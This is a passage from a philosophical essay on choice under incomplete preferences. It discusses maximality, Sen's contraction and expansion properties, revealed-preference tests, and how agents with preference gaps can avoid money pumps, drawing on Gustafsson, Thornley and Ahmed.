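Choices from larger menus reveal more. A *choice function* C assigns to each menu S the options that an agent may choose from it. If there are several, the agent picks one of them. Under **maximality**, the agent may choose an option if and only if the menu contains nothing it prefers to that option:

C(S) = the set of all X in S such that no Y in S satisfies Y ≻ X

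Gustafsson states the same rule in terms of what rationality permits. He doubts that rationality permits either option when there is a preference gap, so "may choose" here means only that the agent can choose the option without being irrational.

With the preferences behind the single-souring pump (A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B), maximality gives these results:

| Menu | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
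| {A, A−} | A |
| {A, B} | A or B |
| {A−, B} | A− or B |
| {A, A−, B} | A or B |

The agent may choose A− when B is the only alternative, but not when A is also available. The agent may choose B in both cases.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two properties that help to describe this pattern:

- **Alpha, the contraction property.** If the agent may choose X from a menu, it may also choose X from any smaller menu that contains X.
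- **Beta, an expansion property.** If the agent may choose either X or Y from a menu, then from any larger menu that includes the original one, it may choose both or neither.

Maximality always satisfies alpha, because removing options from a menu cannot add anything the agent prefers to X. But it violates beta here, because the agent may choose either option from {A−, B}, but once A is added, the agent may still choose B and may no longer choose A−.

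Indifference would not normally lead to this violation. If the agent were indifferent between A− and B, then A, which it prefers to A−, should also be preferred to B. Adding A would then rule out both A− and B, as beta requires. Under maximality, beta fails exactly when the agent has no preference between two options and prefers some third option to one of them but not to the other. Raz's mark of incommensurability, read as a claim about preference, describes the same pattern. By Weak Insensitivity to Souring, every preference gap in Gustafsson's sense involves such a pattern.

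However, maximality uses only strict preferences, so the table would be the same for an agent that is indifferent where this one has gaps. Like the souring test, the violation of beta indicates a gap only if we assume that indifference is transitive enough to rule out such an agent. Van Hees and colleagues also claim that small-improvement cases need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. The violation of beta seems to fit this view, because we would expect it from someone who can't compare B with either version of A, but it is harder to explain in someone who regards A− and B as equally good.

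### Interchangeable options

Economists commonly believe that the preferences a person's choices reveal must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this, arguing that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what someone chooses. Their theory relaxes a standard assumption called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose an agent may not choose Y from some menu that contains it. The two versions of the axiom differ in what follows:

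- **Standard axiom.** The agent may never choose Y when *any* of the options it may choose from that menu is available.
- **Weaker axiom.** There is *at least one* option it may choose from that menu in whose presence it may never choose Y.

The agent with a preference gap violates the standard axiom. It may choose B but not A− from {A, A−, B}, yet it may choose A− from {A−, B}. It satisfies the weaker axiom, because it may choose A from the larger menu and never chooses A− when A is available.

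In terms of choice, an agent is indifferent between two options if replacing one with the other never changes which of the remaining options it may choose. The agent is not indifferent between A and B in this sense, because it may choose A− when the alternative is B but not when the alternative is A. Someone who saw only a choice between A and B would miss this difference.

Like Bales and colleagues' definition of equal value, this test presupposes that indifference is transitive, so it will not persuade someone who denies that.

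### How an eligible option drops out

If the agent makes a single choice from {A, A−, B}, it never ends up with A−. It is also safe in some cases where it compares the options two at a time, picks a winner and discards the loser. The result depends on the order:

| First comparison | Second comparison | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| A− and B | The winner and A | A or B |
| A and A− | A and B | A or B |
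| A and B | The winner and A− | A, B or A− |

In the first row, the agent may choose A− over B but then chooses A over A−. In the last row, the agent may choose B over A before comparing A with A−, and may then choose A− over B. The single-souring pump uses this order, except that the tree ends immediately if the agent keeps A.

In that row, maximality allows both A and B at the first comparison, but a trade leaves the agent with only one of them. If it could keep both, A would still rule out A−. It can end up with A− only because it picks one of two eligible options and then chooses as if the other had never been available.

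Maximality alone therefore does not protect the agent. It implies that A− is ineligible in one menu and eligible in another, but it does not specify which menu matters at node 2, so the agent needs a further rule.

### Which menu counts at each node

The simplest rule is to recompute the menu at every node from the endings the agent can still reach. This is Gustafsson's naive choice, combined with maximality. Alternatively, the agent can use the original menu throughout, so that an ending it ruled out at the start stays ruled out. This is the whole-tree version of Thornley's rule.

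Gustafsson also discusses Arif Ahmed's policy of *self-regulation*. The agent first works out which endings it would choose if it could choose once among the endings of all available plans. It then avoids, if it can, any move that might lead to a different ending through later choices that are not irrational. The table applies these policies, and backward induction with the minimal precaution rule, to three of the earlier trees.

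| Policy | Single-souring tree | Dual-souring tree | Precaution tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the menu | A, B or A− | A, B, A− or B− | A, B or B− |
| Keep the original menu | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Self-regulation | A | A, B, A− or B− | B |
| Backward induction with precaution | A | A, B, A− or B− | A− |

An agent that recomputes its menu never pays the fee for A in the precaution tree. At nodes 1 and 2 it can still reach A, so it rejects both soured versions. It may later take B− at node 4, but this does not violate the Principle of Unexploitability because it never had B. However, it can lose money in the single-souring tree, where precaution would have prevented the loss.

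The agent avoids every soured option in all three trees only with the original menu. One drawback, as with Thornley's rule, is that the agent must give up Decision-Tree Separability.

The policy also needs to specify when a menu begins. Suppose the exploiter trades the lawyer the orchestra seat for her job, waits a year and then offers her the job back for a fee. If she treats this as a new problem, A is not on the menu and she may accept. If her menus never expire, an offer she declined at 25 could still restrict her choices at 50. This difficulty is less serious in money-pump arguments, because the agent knows the whole series in advance and can treat it as one problem. Outside them, the starting point is partly arbitrary, and an exploiter could take advantage of that.

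Self-regulation is compatible with Separability, because at each node it depends only on what the agent can still reach. But like the precaution rules, it makes the agent refuse the first trade in the single-souring tree even if the agent would have kept B. And in the dual-souring tree, the agent cannot avoid the risk of a soured option, because either initial move might lead to one.

In the precaution tree, self-regulation does better:

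- At node 3, refusing B might lead to B−, so the agent takes B.
- At node 2, it refuses A−−, because A is still available by refusing every later offer.
- At node 1, it refuses A− for the same reason, and ends up with B.

The agent's reason for refusing A−− at node 2 is odd. It rejects A−− because of A, although its own policy will make it take B at the next node, so it will never get A. Under backward induction, the agent would compare A−− only with B, and it has no preference between them.

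Gustafsson considers self-regulation mainly as a defence of cyclic preferences. He objects that it leaves agents vulnerable to the arguments that support backward induction, and he claims that this objection works in every decision problem his case for Expected Utility Theory relies on. Ahmed has replied that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know what rationality requires. Ahmed has also suggested that an agent should hold fixed what it would choose later and pick an option whose result it would choose from among the results of all available sequences. Gustafsson replies that this is basically self-regulation again and so assumes what Ahmed needs to show.

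That reply seems stronger against cyclic preferences than against gaps. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will prefer another option to whichever of the three it ends up with. The self-regulating agent in the precaution tree ends up with B and prefers nothing else in the tree to it. The rationale for its policy may be odd, but it is hard to identify anything the agent has lost by following that policy.

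### A test for observing a gap

On a behavioural reading, it should be possible to see an agent's gaps in what it does. Thornley describes a way of doing this in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose we already know that an agent prefers A with an extra dollar (A+) to plain A. We then make three offers:

1. We offer a choice between A and B, and the agent takes A. It therefore does not strictly prefer B.
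2. We offer B in exchange for A, and the agent accepts. It therefore does not strictly prefer A.
3. We offer A+ in exchange for B, and the agent refuses.

After the second offer, the agent could still be indifferent between A and B. But if it were, the extra dollar should have made it accept the third offer, so its refusal shows that it has a preference gap.

The test works only if any improvement breaks indifference and the agent's preferences stay the same between offers. It can also miss a gap that exists, because an agent with a gap is free to accept A+. An agent that flips a fair coin whenever it has no preference takes A, trades it for B and then refuses A+ only one time in eight. An agent that always keeps what it has would refuse to trade A for B, so it would never reach the offer of A+. To detect its gap, we would have to vary what it starts with and see whether it keeps B as readily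 as A.

*Choices without preferences* uses incomplete preferences to explain people's tendency to keep what they have, the sunk cost effect, and other behaviour that psychologists often regard as anomalous. If the explanation is right, some apparent mistakes are reasonable ways of choosing when preferences do not settle the matter. The same behaviour would make preference gaps harder to detect, since a person who sticks with her first choice can look as if she had preferred it all along.

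*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) calls it challenging to separate strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness. One experimental design for doing so lets subjects select several options from a menu. In one treatment they have to choose, and in another they can avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. The option to delay helps distinguish indecisiveness from indifference, because an undecided person may have a reason to pay for more time, while an indifferent person has little reason to. Each subject made 50 decisions. For about 55% of subjects, utility maximization or one of two models of incomplete preferences explained their choices well.

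More data may not settle the question. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without Completeness, testing whether someone's choices are consistent with maximizing a preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. They also deal with cases where the analyst sees only some of the options that a person would choose from a menu. This is usual outside the laboratory, where we see the lawyer take one job but don't learn whether she would have been equally willing to take the other. They use their toolkit to compare complete and incomplete models on data from three existing experiments.

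### Whether a rule-following agent looks complete

Thornley's rule forbids an agent to take anything it likes less than an option it has turned down, so once the agent has given up A for B, it will always take B over A−. One commenter suggested that the agent therefore now in effect prefers B to A−, and another asked whether an observer who saw only its decisions would ever find a violation of Completeness. If not, the rule would protect preference gaps only by removing any sign of them from the agent's behaviour.

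Thornley agrees that such an agent's preferences become "functionally complete", but only once it has turned down a wide enough range of options. More precisely, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent must have turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the two. Depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen.

Suppose, for example, that the only options are A, A−, B and B−, with a gap between each version of A and each version of B. If the agent trades A for B, the rule excludes A−. If it later trades B back for A, the rule also excludes B−. But the gap between A and B remains, because no option is better than either of them, so by Thornley's condition the agent never becomes functionally complete.

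Yet this doesn't quite answer the commenter's question about the observer. From then on, the agent takes either A or B when both are available, and it never accepts a soured option when A or B is available. A complete ranking with A and B tied at the top fits these choices, so an observer could not distinguish the remaining gap from indifference from these choices alone.

The observer can still uncover the gap by offering a new option, A+, which is better than A. If the agent has B and turns down A+, it was not indifferent between A and B. But because it has now turned down something better than A, the rule excludes A in future choices. The agent will then always take B over A, which hides the gap from later tests. Thornley's reply therefore works well if new and better options keep appearing, and less well if the agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set.

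Another commenter argued that the agent has to complete its preferences in advance if chance can determine which trades it faces. We can see the worry by replacing the first choice in the dual-souring tree with a fair coin toss. Heads gives the agent a choice between A− and B, and tails gives it a choice between A and B−. Before the toss, it can consider four plans, which have these average scores in the model with two utility functions:

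| If heads | If tails | Average u₁ | Average u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− | B− | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 5 | 5 |
| A− | A | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| B | B− | −0.5 | 9.5 |

The plan in the first row scores lower than the plan in the second on both functions. It is worse even without comparing averages, since it gives an even chance of A− or B−, while the second plan gives an even chance of A or B, the same options without the fee. But Thornley's rule doesn't exclude the inferior plan, because the agent turned down nothing before the toss and may take either option afterwards.

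The example supports the claim that the agent needs to settle something in advance, but it doesn't show that the agent must complete its preferences. The agent avoids the inferior plan if it always follows u₁ or always follows u₂, but it can also adopt the plan of taking B after heads and A after tails, which doesn't require ranking A against B.

It is also debatable whether an agent that decides only after the toss has made a mistake. If the coin lands heads and the agent takes A−, it has not passed up A, since A was never available to it. The loss appears only when we compare complete plans. A defender of preference gaps who judges agents by their choices at each node can accept this result, but one who judges them by their plans has to add a requirement to Thornley's rule.

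### Fixing what the choices are about

Some participants objected more generally that decision theory is concerned only with agents' external behaviour. On this view, an agent that remembers its past choices and acts consistently with them counts as having complete preferences, however it represents those preferences internally.

Thornley replies that if we know nothing about what an agent prefers, we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences concern flavours, it has paid to end up with the flavour it started with. If they concern sequences of trades, it may have got the sequence it wanted. We have to decide what the agent's preferences are about before we can predict that it will change its behaviour.

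Money-pump arguments therefore depend on a choice of the objects of preference. Once we make that choice, Thornley argues, we can observe violations of Completeness without examining how the agent works. He treats A, B and A+ as the options and observes which trades the agent accepts. A critic could still describe the refusal of A+ as part of a complicated but complete preference over histories. But the same kind of redescription would excuse the agent with the ice cream, leaving no money-pump argument for Completeness to defend.

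This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a defender of gaps has more to explain. If the objects are jobs and fees, an agent that takes either A− or B when it has no history, but always takes B once it has turned down A, does not have a constant pattern of choice over them. In that case, either its preferences changed or they don't fully determine its choices.

### Patterns of choice and mental rankings

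The difference matters because Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences fixed throughout each tree. He sees nothing irrational in revising them. But he thinks the argument against certain preferences has succeeded if an agent has to give them up to avoid becoming a money pump.

On a narrow behavioural reading, an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the loss only because the preference gap between A− and B closes. At the start of the single-souring tree, the agent would take either A− or B in a choice between them, but at node 2 it reliably takes B. If its preferences are just its current dispositions to choose, it has acquired a preference for B over A−.

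Gustafsson's own account, on which a preference is a disposition to arrive at a mental ranking, does not have this consequence. The lawyer who has moved to the orchestra can compare it with her old job minus the fee without arriving at a ranking. She stays because of the rule, and she still has a preference gap. On this account, choices are evidence of preferences, but a rule for breaking deadlocks can produce the same choices as a preference would.

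A defender of gaps who wants to use Thornley's rule therefore does better with the mental reading, or with a behavioural reading that covers how the agent would choose under different histories. On either reading, the gap can remain while the agent's choices change. The dispute is then again about Decision-Tree Separability and whether taking A− at node 2 would be irrational.

But the mental reading makes Completeness a more demanding requirement. The agent that settles every gap using u₂, the function that favours fulfilment, takes B over A, B over A−, and A over A−, just as it would if it cared only about maximizing u₂. On the behavioural reading, its preferences are complete, and it is not vulnerable to a money pump. On the mental reading, it has gaps, because it does not rank the two careers before applying its tie-breaker. If Gustafsson's argument succeeds, the Principle of Preferential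 Invulnerability then implies that the agent is irrational, even though it chooses exactly as an agent with complete preferences would.

Gustafsson made insensitivity to souring part of the idea of a gap because a distinction between gaps and indifference would not matter if it had no practical consequences. But for an agent with a fixed tie-breaker, the distinction between a gap and a strict preference also makes no difference to what it chooses. If the case against gaps rests on what they could lead an agent to do, it is unclear why this agent should have to remove its gaps.
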